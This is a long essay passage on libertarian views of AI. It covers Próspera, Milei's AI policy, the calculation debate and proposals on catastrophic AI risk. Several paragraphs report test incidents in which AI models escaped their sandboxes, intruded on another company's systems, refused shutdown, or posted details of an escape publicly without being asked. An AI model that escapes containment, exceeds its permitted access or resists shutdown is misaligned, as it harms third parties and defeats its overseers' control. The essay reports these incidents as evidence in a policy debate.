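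Minicircle has since moved the trial of its next therapy, based on a protein called klotho, to the Bahamas, after a new law there offered a route to approval. Flook (2026), in *Unregulated gene therapy for longevity to launch*, reported that the company planned to sell the therapy in Honduras, the Bahamas or Panama before any rigorous trial. Montana has passed a law, which Anzinger helped to create, allowing clinics to sell treatments that have completed only the first phase of testing. Libertarians can fairly call this competition between jurisdictions. Such competition would be less welcome if the product were a dangerous virus, because its maker could also move to wherever the rules were loosest.

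Minicircle's injection is an easy case for libertarians because the physical risk falls on people who volunteered for it, and a plasmid doesn't spread from one person to another. Próspera's experience therefore provides little evidence about technology that could harm outsiders.

### The dispute with Honduras

Próspera got its freedom from the Honduran Congress, in a way that should make people who distrust legislatures uncomfortable. CSIS's *Engines of Prosperity* describes the case for such zones, whose supporters think that better rules inside a zone can make up for a country's weak institutions. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a hostile account from a left-wing outlet, records that the Supreme Court struck down an earlier version of the law behind Próspera in October 2012 for violating national sovereignty. Two months later Congress removed four judges who had opposed the law.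 In January 2013 it amended the constitution to allow new zones, known by the Spanish initials ZEDE, and it passed the enabling law later that year.

A later Congress voted unanimously in April 2022 to repeal the law. Próspera said it had raised more than $100 million by then, according to Crowell & Moring's *A Crypto Libertarian Paradise Just Lost An Existential Battle With Honduras*, and it announced that it would carry on. Late in 2022 it took Honduras to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and governments, arguing that the country had promised it long-term legal stability. It is claiming about $10.78 billion, nearly a third of what Honduras produces in a year. That is roughly 100 times what Próspera said it had raised, so most of the claim must be for value it expected to create in the future.

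In September 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. Honduras had left ICSID shortly before, but it rejoined in August 2026 (Gómez, 2026, *Honduras ICSID Return*). Próspera kept operating and continued to pursue its claim. In September 2026 it appointed its own civil prosecutor. Attorney general Dagoberto Aspra said the appointment had no basis in Honduran law (Lopez, 2026, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*). Aspra's office then filed a criminal complaint accusing Próspera executives of treason and of usurping public functions (Quintero, 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). The next day Próspera asked for talks. That same week, Cruz (2026), in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, still warned investors that the zones "remain legally void".

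Próspera's supporters say the Honduran government is breaking its word, while its Honduran critics say the company ignores the country's highest court. Flores (2026), in *Próspera*, an editorial for Radio Progreso, cites the company as proof that the law punishes only the weak. Both complaints have some merit, and Próspera's private arbitrators can't settle either, because Honduras never agreed to accept their rulings.

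The zone's private institutions screen businesses, inspect clinics and do other work that governments do elsewhere. But they operate within a legal framework that states provide. Governments wrote most of the available rulebooks, Honduran criminal law still applies, and Próspera's best hope of compensation is a tribunal that governments created by treaty. When the Supreme Court ruled against the zones, people who had planned to open a gene-therapy clinic there backed off.

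### Milei and AI

Milei became president in December 2023. He named one of his dogs after Murray Rothbard, but says that in practice he is a minarchist. In May 2024 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google, Apple and Meta in California. His adviser Demian Reidel was promoting Argentina as a future world centre for AI, with cheap energy, plenty of empty land and far lighter regulation than Europe's.

Some of Javier Milei's deregulation in Argentina had quick results. A decree from his first month in office opened the satellite internet market, and Elon Musk's Starlink was selling connections there by March 2024. Libertarians would predict this sort of success, because the product already existed and only legal barriers kept it out.

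To attract AI companies, Milei offered incentives as well as removing barriers. His main legal tool was RIGI, a scheme for large investments that Congress passed in mid-2024 as part of Law 27,742. Technology projects worth at least $200 million can qualify. They pay 25 per cent tax on profits instead of up to 35 per cent, and the state promises not to worsen their tax, customs and currency rules for 30 years. Investors can take disputes to international arbitration, including ICSID.

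A libertarian can welcome the lower tax but should have doubts about who gets it. A $300 million data centre qualifies, while a local firm that spends $3 million on a smaller one pays the ordinary rate, so the tax break is not a general rule that applies to everyone. The 30-year promise also has the same weakness as the one Próspera relied on, because a later Congress may repeal it.

In October 2025, OpenAI and an energy company called Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Argentina, the largest AI project announced under the scheme. They spoke of up to $25 billion and 500 megawatts of computing capacity, but the letter doesn't oblige anyone to build the centre or spend the money. Even a finished data centre would be weak evidence about the effects of light regulation, because cheap power and a tax concession might have attracted it anyway.

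Milei's government has also sought to use AI in policing. In July 2024 its security ministry issued Resolution 710/2024, which set up a unit to apply AI to tasks such as monitoring social media and predicting future crimes from past crime data. Monitoring people who are not suspected of anything would be hard to justify even on minarchist grounds.

### Cutting public science

As a candidate, Milei questioned what Argentina gained from CONICET, its main public research organisation, and suggested leaving its work to the private sector. In office he kept it open but reduced the science ministry to a lower-ranking department and cut its funding. Grupo EPC, a group that tracks Argentine research spending, calculated that national spending on science and technology fell by about a third in real terms in 2024, and from roughly 0.30 to 0.21 per cent of GDP. A 2021 law had required spending to reach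 1 per cent of GDP by 2032. Congress dropped the law's yearly targets when it passed the 2026 budget.

Kealey's theory predicts that private money will replace much of what the government withdrew, while the American studies of public research predict that Argentina will eventually become less productive than it would have been. Neither prediction is easy to check yet, because research usually takes years to affect the economy. It will also be hard to isolate the effect of the science cuts, because Milei was cutting most other spending to end a chronic deficit, during a recession and very high inflation.

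Milei's plans for AI relied on earlier public research. In December 2024 his government announced a nuclear programme to power data centres, built around a small reactor designed by INVAP, a company owned by the province of Río Negro. INVAP grew out of Argentina's public nuclear research in the 1970s. Milei was therefore promoting the results of publicly funded research while winding down that funding, though INVAP's existence doesn't prove that the money was well spent.

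One zone and one presidency would be weak evidence even if both had gone smoothly. Próspera attracts people who already like its rules, and it has been in a legal dispute for most of its short existence, so its supporters can blame Honduras for whatever went wrong. Milei's supporters can blame the economy he inherited. More importantly, neither Próspera nor Milei's government has had to stop a private developer from endangering large numbers of people who never agreed to the risk.

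## Does the case against central planning apply to AI?

Libertarians often compare AI regulators to socialist central planners, who tried to run whole economies. Whether that comparison is fair is a separate question from whether powerful AI could finally make central planning work. Powerful AI here means AI that matches or exceeds expert humans across most intellectual work and can act on its own. Someone can think that a safety inspector is nothing like a planner and also doubt that any machine will ever plan an economy well. Both questions go back to a dispute among economists that began in Vienna after the First World War.

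### The socialist calculation debate

The Viennese economist Otto Neurath argued that the First World War had shown governments could plan a complex economy, perhaps even without money. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Ludwig von Mises (1920) replied that if the state owns all the machines, land and raw materials, nobody trades them, so they have no market prices. Planners then can't work out which workable method costs least. Suppose they can build a power line with ten tonnes of copper, or with five tonnes of aluminium and 400 extra hours of labour. Engineers can confirm that both lines would work, but they can't add tonnes of metal to hours of work to find out which takes more away from other uses. A firm can use market prices to compare the total cost of each line.

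The economist Lynne Kiesling explains in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* that Mises took socialism's aim of raising the living standards of the poor as given. He argued that planners would have no rational way to pursue it, not that socialism was impossible.

In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could set prices itself by trial and error. The board would start with a guess, then lower the price of tractors if they piled up and raise it if they ran out. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange suggested that computers could now solve the equations directly. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* quotes his description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

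Hayek thought Lange had assumed away the hard part, which is how the board would learn what people want and what resources are available so that it could find the right prices. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) sums up Hayek's answer as the claim that people discover these things rather than start out with them. Hayek's 1945 essay stressed that the knowledge is scattered, and he later put more emphasis on the idea that much of it doesn't exist until people compete. For example, nobody knows the cheapest way to make a tractor until rival firms have tried to undercut each other. He also doubted that a board could keep a price list for ships, buildings and machines made to order, since hardly any two are the same.

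Many economists believed Lange had won, until the planned economies stagnated and collapsed. Their collapse is strong evidence against Soviet planning, in which officials mostly gave factories quantity targets, but weaker evidence against Lange's scheme, which the Soviet Union never tried.

### Is alignment a form of planning?

Adam Thierer's article in City Journal applies this debate to alignment, which he defines as AI labs' efforts to make their systems behave consistently with human goals and values. He thinks Hayek would say that alignment "is not a computable math equation", and that people who treat it as one will end up with authoritarian schemes, like the planners who thought they could solve society as a maths problem. He cites Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture, which warned against experts who believe they understand society well enough to direct it. Thierer fears that technical alignment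 will become a pretext for political control, and asks whose values AI will follow and who will impose them.

The lawyer Preston Byrne (2026) similarly complains in *Who Aligns the Aligners?* that some supporters of regulation want total state control and have no evidence that it is the right response.

By Thierer's own definition, though, alignment is something a company does to its product, and it no more directs society than a carmaker's brake tests do. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. One can call that a malfunction without a theory of the good society, and on libertarian principles it was also an intrusion on somebody else's property.

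Thierer is right that alignment isn't an equation. Developers have no formula that guarantees good behaviour, so they train a model, test it and try to correct whatever goes wrong, which is the kind of trial and error Hayek recommended. But without a formula, developers don't fully know what their own models will do, so Hayek's warning about pretended knowledge applies to a company that declares its model safe as well as to an official who declares it dangerous.

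It is more reasonable to ask whose values a model should follow when it answers millions of people's questions about religion or politics, because no single set of answers will suit everyone. If companies offer models with different values, people can choose between them, but if one authority imposes its values on every model, Hayek's objection applies in full. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* gives the example of China's requirement that generative AI adhere to state ideology. Hayek's objection is a good reason to limit what governments may demand of a model, but not a reason to care less about whether the model does what its makers intend.

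Hayek's argument is strongest against nationalising the AI labs. A single owner would decide which research to pursue, and if it chose badly, no rival would be trying something else.

How far the argument applies to licensing depends on what officials have to decide. If they must judge whether a model's benefits will exceed its harms, they have to foresee uses that the model's customers haven't thought of yet, and Hayek argues convincingly that nobody can do this. Officials could instead refuse a licence only to models that would help an untrained person make a nerve agent. They would then need to know some chemistry and a lot about the model, but very little about the economy.

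The case against central planning hardly applies to testing a model for dangerous behaviour. Whether a model will help make a nerve agent is a scientific question, the kind on which Hayek thought a panel of experts might know best. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) objects that people treat AI as a single thing to be governed, which lets any risk justify sweeping oversight. It describes a narrower proposal, in which governments set safety goals and licensed private organisations check whether AI systems meet them. Testers can look only for dangers that somebody has thought of, so a model that passes may still be dangerous. This is also a knowledge problem, but it doesn't make testing a form of central planning.

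Thierer's fear of a pretext is an argument about power. Officials who start by testing for nerve agents might later use the same authority to test for unwelcome opinions, however much they know. The "kill switches" he opposes raise the same concern, because they would let a government take control of AI systems. Hayek's account of prices can't show whether such misuse is likely, since that depends on how agencies behave and what the courts allow.

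### Could AI know enough to plan?

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) suggested that even if Hayek was right about decentralisation, AI may have changed the argument. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) developed this idea into a mathematical model of who should own and control things.

One of their examples is a chain of cafés with a headquarters and local managers. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so it matters who owns the shops and ovens. A manager who owns her café still has it if she quarrels with headquarters, which gives her more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. But headquarters can coordinate the cafés better if it owns them all. In the model, local ownership is better as long as the manager's knowledge can't be transferred, which is Hayek's conclusion.

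AI may be able to extract that knowledge from sales records, transcripts and sensors and send it to headquarters. In a chain of two cafés, central ownership is then certain to be more efficient if

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times as valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs all the cafés together, and α is the fraction of that effort's ordinary value that she could get without headquarters. If she could get a fifth of that value on her own, coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

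Headquarters also has to process all the information. Suppose a chain has 100 cafés, α is still a fifth, and headquarters can keep track of only 25 cafés. The model then guarantees that central ownership is better only if coordination makes effort about 4.8 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, coordination needs to make effort only about 1.2 times as valuable.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in American retailing. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. In 1987 Walmart began linking every store by satellite to its headquarters, where managers decide what each store stocks. The four largest firms' share of retail sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. These facts fit the theory, but much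 of the change came before modern AI, and big chains may have grown for other reasons, such as their power to bargain with suppliers.

AI could also encourage decentralization. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that much of a franchise's hard-won knowledge, such as how to market its products and run its supply chain, is at headquarters, while the local manager follows a manual. A café owner with a good AI might forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He is right to, because the model takes the value of the cafés' output as given and doesn't address how a planner would decide what an oven is worth.

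### What the data leave out

Many Austrians reply that the most important knowledge can't be collected because it doesn't exist yet. Davidson uses Kiesling's example of a can of sparkling water. If someone asked what you would pay for one, you probably couldn't say. You find out at the airport, when you can pay $1.99 or fill your bottle at the fountain for free, or after a five-mile walk on a hot day, when the can costs $1.49. On this view, your preference doesn't exist until you have to choose.

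A planner that can predict what people will buy might not need to know what they want. Davidson accepts that an AI with weather reports and past sales could forecast the demand for cold drinks, and *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) defends planning partly by arguing that ordinary machine learning can forecast demand where people's habits change slowly. The sparkling water example is therefore weaker than it looks, but it does show that sales data come from what people choose to buy at particular prices. A planner that replaced shops with rations would stop receiving those data.

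Forecasting is harder for products that don't exist yet. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 although the company's market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People wanted one only after they had seen it. This is good evidence against relying on surveys, but it doesn't show that an AI couldn't have made Morita's guess and tested it the same way, by putting the product on sale.

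Davidson thinks it couldn't, because AI learns from data about the past while entrepreneurs look forward. This part of the argument was doubtful even in 2024 and is weaker now. In 2017 the program AlphaZero had already taught itself to play chess better than any human without studying human games. A better objection is that chess has a rule for deciding who has won. Stephen Phelan, whom Kiesling quotes, notes that people always have to give an AI its goals. An AI in a market could try to make a profit, but it would then need prices just as other entrepreneurs do.

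A planner could still use AI to launch products and see what sells, but one planner, however clever, will probably back fewer conflicting guesses than thousands of owners who disagree and risk their own money. *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) argues that abolishing the market would remove these entrepreneurs and that no AI could recreate them. AI may turn out to be able to replace them, but the planner would have to let many AIs compete with each other, and would end up with something very like a market.

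Supporters of planning have a good answer to Mises on capital goods. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed that a planner who knows the available resources, the methods of production and the goals can calculate what each resource is worth. If one more tonne of copper would let the economy produce extra goods that the planner values at $8,000, copper has an accounting price of $8,000 a tonne. Planners can therefore have prices without a market if they already have the data, but Hayek objected that they don't have it. This helps explain why Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, describe a stalemate between the Austrians and the socialists who want to plan by computer.

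A recent simulation shows how much the comparison between planning and markets depends on who has the data. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computer planner with simulated markets in an artificial economy of 150 industries. Each system was scored on shortages, inequality, pollution and other failures, with lower scores being better. In test runs, the planner averaged 0.11, an ordinary market 0.31 and an improved market 0.27. But the planner knew which industries supplied which others, and the market firms did not use this information. About 41 per cent of industries in a typical run had no firms, and the program assumed that the planner never violated anyone's rights. Fernández Salguero points out these flaws himself and concludes that the result doesn't show planning is better. The program also treats innovation only as a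 penalty that can grow or shrink, so it can't represent the invention of new products.

Even a planner with excellent data would face an economy that keeps changing, because other people would have AI too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machines may multiply the situations a planner has to consider, and compare this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A million AI agents that trade with each other form about 500 billion possible pairs, and ten times as many agents form about a hundred times as many pairs. A planner could ignore most of these pairs or forbid private agents, but a ban would also prevent any discoveries those agents might have made. Nobody has measured whether AI adds to an economy's complexity faster than it helps a planner understand it.

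Some events may remain unpredictable even with better computers. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) reports the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that AI will narrow the range of likely outcomes for many problems, but not by much for some complex systems. Entrepreneurs can't predict these systems either. Their advantage is that they place different bets, so they don't all fail together.

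### Planning inside the firm

Some corporations plan on the scale of small countries, which seems to contradict the claim that central planning can't work. Rothbard answered that they can do so only because there are markets outside them. "There can be no implicit estimates without an explicit market," he wrote, in a passage Davidson quotes. Walmart can tell whether its lorries are worth running because it knows what other companies charge to carry goods. A firm that owned everything would have nothing to compare its costs with, so Rothbard thought that no firm could grow that large without falling into chaos. Davidson also cites General Motors, which had centralised its decisions by 1924 and then discovered in a downturn that it had no reliable figures for its car sales. It had to get them from dealers and from an outside firm that tracked registrations.

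The largest AI companies also plan internally when their managers decide which research teams get computing power worth billions of dollars. Managers can check these decisions against outside prices as long as other companies rent out similar chips. If one company came to own the chip factories, the power stations and a workforce of AI systems, it would have far fewer outside prices to use for comparison. Rothbard would expect it to make expensive mistakes and lose business to smaller rivals. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make such companies more efficient, and warn that economic power on this scale can bring political power through lobbying and control of the information people see.

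If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, the first successful central planner could be a private company. Libertarians who argue from rights would not object to it if it had grown through voluntary trade. Those who follow Hayek should be more worried, because he objected to relying on a single mind, whoever owns it. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI can improve planning within companies and governments but opposes any "monopoly over social knowledge", which a company could hold as easily as a state.

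## What do libertarians want done about powerful AI?

Libertarians disagree about whether powerful AI needs laws of its own. In 2025 and 2026, the best-known free-market think tanks in Washington mostly wanted to rely on existing law. Some libertarians would add narrow rules against catastrophes. Others, including the investor Peter Thiel, worried more that safety rules would lead to an oppressive world government. A few would let governments stop AI development if nothing milder would prevent a disaster.

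### Relying on existing law

Adam Thierer, who works at the R Street Institute, would leave most problems with AI to the laws that already cover fraud, hacking and defective products. Someone who uses a chatbot to cheat a pensioner commits fraud whether or not any statute mentions chatbots. He expects people to adapt to other problems, in line with his general policy of permissionless innovation. In testimony to Congress, he warned that European regulation and many American state and local rules could together burden developers.

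He has also proposed that Congress temporarily block new state AI laws. This is awkward for libertarians, who usually favor competition between jurisdictions. He can reply that a developer can hardly train a separate model for each state, so California's rules end up binding people in Texas. That is a good reply for rules about how companies build models, but not for rules about how a state's own police use them.

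Writers at the Cato Institute hold a similar view. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) was cautious about copying FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. He would reserve new governance for clear market failures that affect AI research and adoption, and for cases where legal uncertainty prevents important development. Both conditions concern obstacles to AI. Harm to outsiders is also a market failure, but his wording seems to cover it only if it hinders research or adoption.

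The economist James Broughel argued in Forbes in 2023 that the case for regulating AI was "surprisingly weak". People who take this view usually want regulators to show evidence of a problem before acting. This makes sense for harms that happen often, because the evidence builds up, but it is much less useful for a catastrophe that might happen only once.

Not all of these writers dismiss catastrophic risk. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, thinks there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. Her Cato colleague Juan Londoño (2026) wrote in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* that people should take loss of control seriously, meaning cases where an AI system acts outside the limits its operators intended. Londoño was responding to Bernie Sanders, who had asked AI companies to pause after several such incidents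 during tests.

Londoño argued for better testing in response to the incidents. He blamed human error for those at Anthropic and Meta, which had accidentally given their models internet access in tests designed to run without it. He worried more about an OpenAI model's intrusion into Hugging Face, because the attack was more complex than the testers had intended. But he thought defenders had also learned from it about a weakness that human attackers could have exploited.

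The point about human error is less reassuring than Londoño suggests, because people will keep making mistakes when they set up tests, and a more capable model could do more damage each time. He also argued that a pause would let attackers catch up, since a skilled team can make up for a weaker model with extra work. That follows if attackers keep improving while defenders stand still. A pause that bound everyone would hold back the attackers' models too, though getting every country to comply would be hard.

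Sanders had also cited a Stanford team that made new viruses with the help of AI. Londoño answered that these viruses infect bacteria and had overcome bacteria resistant to a natural virus, so they might one day treat infections that drugs can't. He is right that this result was good news, but we can't tell from it whether similar methods could help someone design a virus that infects people.

Some conservatives object to this approach. In the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute calls it a "do nothing" strategy. He points to an experiment in which an OpenAI model refused to shut down, and to an Anthropic model, Mythos, that escaped its test environment and posted details of the escape on public websites without being asked. That label is unfair to people who want courts to enforce the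 law against fraud and negligence. But courts mostly act after harm happens, and Thayer's examples are warnings of harm that hasn't happened yet.

### Dean Ball's exception

Dean Ball, who wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, rejects almost as much regulation as Thierer does. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay on his blog Hyperdimensional, he calls himself a classical liberal in most ways that matter for policy, though he also has a conservative's fear of radical change. He opposes laws against algorithmic discrimination, algorithmic pricing and misinformation, as well as pauses and bans on AI development. He even objects to judges and juries second-guessing how companies design their algorithms, which separates him from libertarians who expect lawsuits to take the place of regulation. He thinks existing law is often confusing, overbroad or out of date.

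Ball's one exception is catastrophic risk, by which he means people misusing an advanced AI system to cause enormous damage. He excludes the danger of an AI deciding to kill or enslave humanity, which he is sceptical of. He thinks that some models might already help criminals attack hospitals, banks and power plants, and that biological weapons will probably become a real problem soon.

Ball gives four reasons for letting the state deal with such risks. The simplest is that large-scale death and destruction are very bad. He also argues that national defence is one of the main purposes of a state, so even a small state has to concern itself with catastrophes. Minarchists could accept this second argument without changing their principles, but anarcho-capitalists could not.

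His economic reason is that a company can't lose more than it owns. He imagines someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, and he put the company's value at the time at $800 billion. A $10 billion safeguard that removed a 1 per cent chance of that attack would prevent $50 billion of damage on average. But the company can lose at most $800 billion, so the safeguard would be worth no more than $8 billion to the company's owners, and they would have a financial reason not to buy it.

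Ball suspects his last reason is the most important. Once AI models can serve as weapons, he argues, the national-security agencies will get involved whatever libertarians say. He fears that they will try to keep the best models for themselves, which would give the government an unprecedented tool for tyranny and deprive everyone else of the benefits. In his view, most libertarians who share this fear have responded by denying that the risks exist, which will only briefly delay the agencies' involvement. He wants libertarians to help define a narrow role for the state before officials settle the matter themselves and give it a broad one.

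The narrow role Ball has in mind relies on private institutions between the government and the leading AI companies. He borrows a phrase from the economist Tyler Cowen, who wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that help somewhat with safety and give governments some control but not too much. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft federal bill from June 2026 with a similar arrangement. A government office would license private auditors, and each leading developer would have to hire one. The auditor would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough and suggest improvements, but the draft apparently gave nobody the power to make the company adopt them.

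Ball was more willing to wait in December 2025, when he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that a democratic government is meant to react to problems. He already considered AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat and thought some form of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was very likely within 20 years. In his later essay, he no longer wants to wait for a catastrophe before acting, which is still consistent with reacting to evidence if dangerous capabilities count as evidence.

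### An early test of Ball's prediction

Events in June 2026 supported his prediction about the security agencies. President Trump signed an executive order that was supposed to set up voluntary testing of the most advanced models. Ball argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had in effect created a licensing system. The administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT 5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Ball complained that nobody, including the officials granting approval, knew what a company had to do to get it.

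Ball also thought the delays were expensive. In a passage Willison (2026) quotes, he explained that a new model earns high margins for only a few months before competitors match it, so every week matters. He added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve whichever 100 companies the government approves. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports another complaint, that officials imposed worldwide export controls on leading models with about 90 minutes' notice.

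Thierer could cite the same events as proof that any safety programme, even a voluntary one, will turn into licensing. But Congress had passed no licensing law. Libertarians had largely succeeded in blocking one, and the administration restricted the models anyway. This supports Ball's view that blocking legislation won't prevent state intervention. It doesn't show that his private auditors would have prevented it, because an administration willing to act without clear rules might also ignore an auditor's approval.

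### The quarrel with former allies

Some of Ball's critics had recently been his allies. According to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, he and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, called for "appropriate guardrails" in a New York Times article in 2026. Many effective accelerationists, members of an online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, then denounced Ball as a turncoat who had joined the "safetyists". In his own essay, he denied secretly helping big companies capture their regulators or being a "closet Democrat".

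These attacks were mostly about motives and don't address the $5 trillion example. In *That Untravell'd World* (2026), Ball has since announced that he would join OpenAI in July to lead a new AI policy team. The job gives him an obvious interest in the subject, which is a reason to check his later arguments carefully, but he had made the case for catastrophic-risk rules before he took it. Reason's *AI doom is misguided, not a psyop* (2026) urged supporters of AI to avoid paranoia and bad faith towards people who fear it.

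An article in Compact criticized Ball for being intrigued by the idea that AI might one day perform many of the state's functions, since classical liberals oppose projects to remake the world from above. The article connected this idea with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the top of a world order. If one company's AI might give it that much power, leaving the company alone could lead to the top-down control that classical liberals fear.

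Ball replied that he doesn't expect a singleton. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which changed the world in ways nobody could have predicted. The changes often went against people's wishes but, in his view, eventually left them better off. The comparison is reasonable if many companies keep competing. It wouldn't reassure anyone who expects a single winner, because no manufacturer in the Industrial Revolution had a chance of ruling the world.

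### Fear of a world government

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, fears the government that might be created to control AI more than he fears AI itself. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he said that people who worry about existential risks tend to propose some kind of world government. For AI, he imagined one that controlled every computer and logged every keystroke to stop anyone from programming a dangerous system. Thiel, a Christian, linked this to the Antichrist, a tyrant who would take power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising safety.

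Thiel accepts that technology could destroy us, whereas Marc Andreessen lists existential risk among his enemies' bad ideas. But Thiel thinks a permanent world tyranny is a comparable danger, and he also blames excessive caution for decades of slow progress. He has no detailed policy for preventing a catastrophe. When Douthat pointed out that Palantir's products might be useful to the tyrant Thiel fears, Thiel said he didn't think that was what he was building.

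Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, replied to Thiel in 2023 in an article called *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world*. Economics supports that claim, because preventing a catastrophe is a public good and voluntary funding for it will probably fall short, as Friedman feared it might for national defence. But the claim is too sweeping if it covers minarchists, who already accept a state that protects people from attack.

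Thiel's argument also leaves out the measures between doing nothing and world government. International inspectors have checked civilian nuclear plants for decades without becoming a government. Thiel could answer that computers are easier to hide than uranium plants, so inspectors would need to watch far more of ordinary life. That worry is serious for a treaty that covers small computers, but much weaker for one limited to huge data centres, which use as much electricity as a city.

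How much risk of tyranny is worth accepting depends partly on values. Suppose a treaty would cut the chance of human extinction from 5 to 3 per cent but raise the chance of a lasting world tyranny from 1 to 2 per cent. The treaty is worth signing unless tyranny is more than twice as bad as extinction. Some people might think it is. Others might not, but still reject the treaty because they think it would raise the chance of tyranny by much more.

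### Stopping AI as a last resort

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leans libertarian on many other questions, wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argued that a superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everybody, so countries should agree by treaty to stop building one. In a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a data centre that broke such an agreement.

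This proposal is startling from anyone with libertarian sympathies, but it need not contradict the non-aggression principle. In Friedman's Russian roulette example, the target may use force before the gun fires. A researcher at Anthropic, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. If a single project carried that much risk, its developer would be threatening everyone on Earth in the same way that the person holding the gun threatens the target.

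A libertarian who accepts the comparison still has to consider the innocent people a bombing could kill, such as a data centre's staff and neighbours. Rothbard would not have allowed anyone to kill them to stop the owner. Inspections, court orders and limits on chip sales would raise fewer objections. Yudkowsky's case also depends heavily on his confidence that nothing milder will work, a confidence that Ball and the think tanks don't share.

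### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a plan for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to the summary of their statement in the AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), they thought AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

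Ball opposes pauses but defended the letter, arguing that people should prepare when a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance of a storm. Thierer called it outrageous for leading labs to seek limits on the whole industry, and predicted that a global "gatekeeper" would fail to restrain China and would weaken America. Ball is right to distinguish preparing for a slowdown from starting one, but Thierer has some reason to doubt that governments would build tools for a slowdown and leave them unused.

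In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

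Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) gave the obvious libertarian answer in its headline, and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to place outside evaluators inside AI companies and compared them to bank examiners. The article cast doubt on their neutrality, since bank examiners work for federal agencies. R Street's Marc Hyden agreed that companies should regulate themselves, and noted that earlier predictions of doom had failed, including one based on the Mayan calendar.

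The failed doomsday prediction based on the Mayan calendar is not evidence about AI, and no one would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. The argument for self-regulation is better, because a company can slow its own work without permission. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, probably because American antitrust law limits agreements between competitors.

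Congress could exempt safety agreements between AI companies from antitrust law without forcing any company to join. This would be more libertarian than the solutions Amodei proposed, since Rothbard thought businesses should be free to make agreements like these. The four companies could then promise to slow down together and let outsiders check that they do. Any member could still cheat, and newcomers or Chinese companies could stay out, so the agreement might gain only a few months. The companies could also use it to hide price fixing.

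In October the White House and some leading companies announced voluntary commitments on frontier AI (the most advanced models). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) considered them in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. A week later, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) warned that the government's power to punish AI companies had few clear limits and threatened free speech. Ball had made much the same complaint in June about approvals without published rules.

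### The bills in Congress

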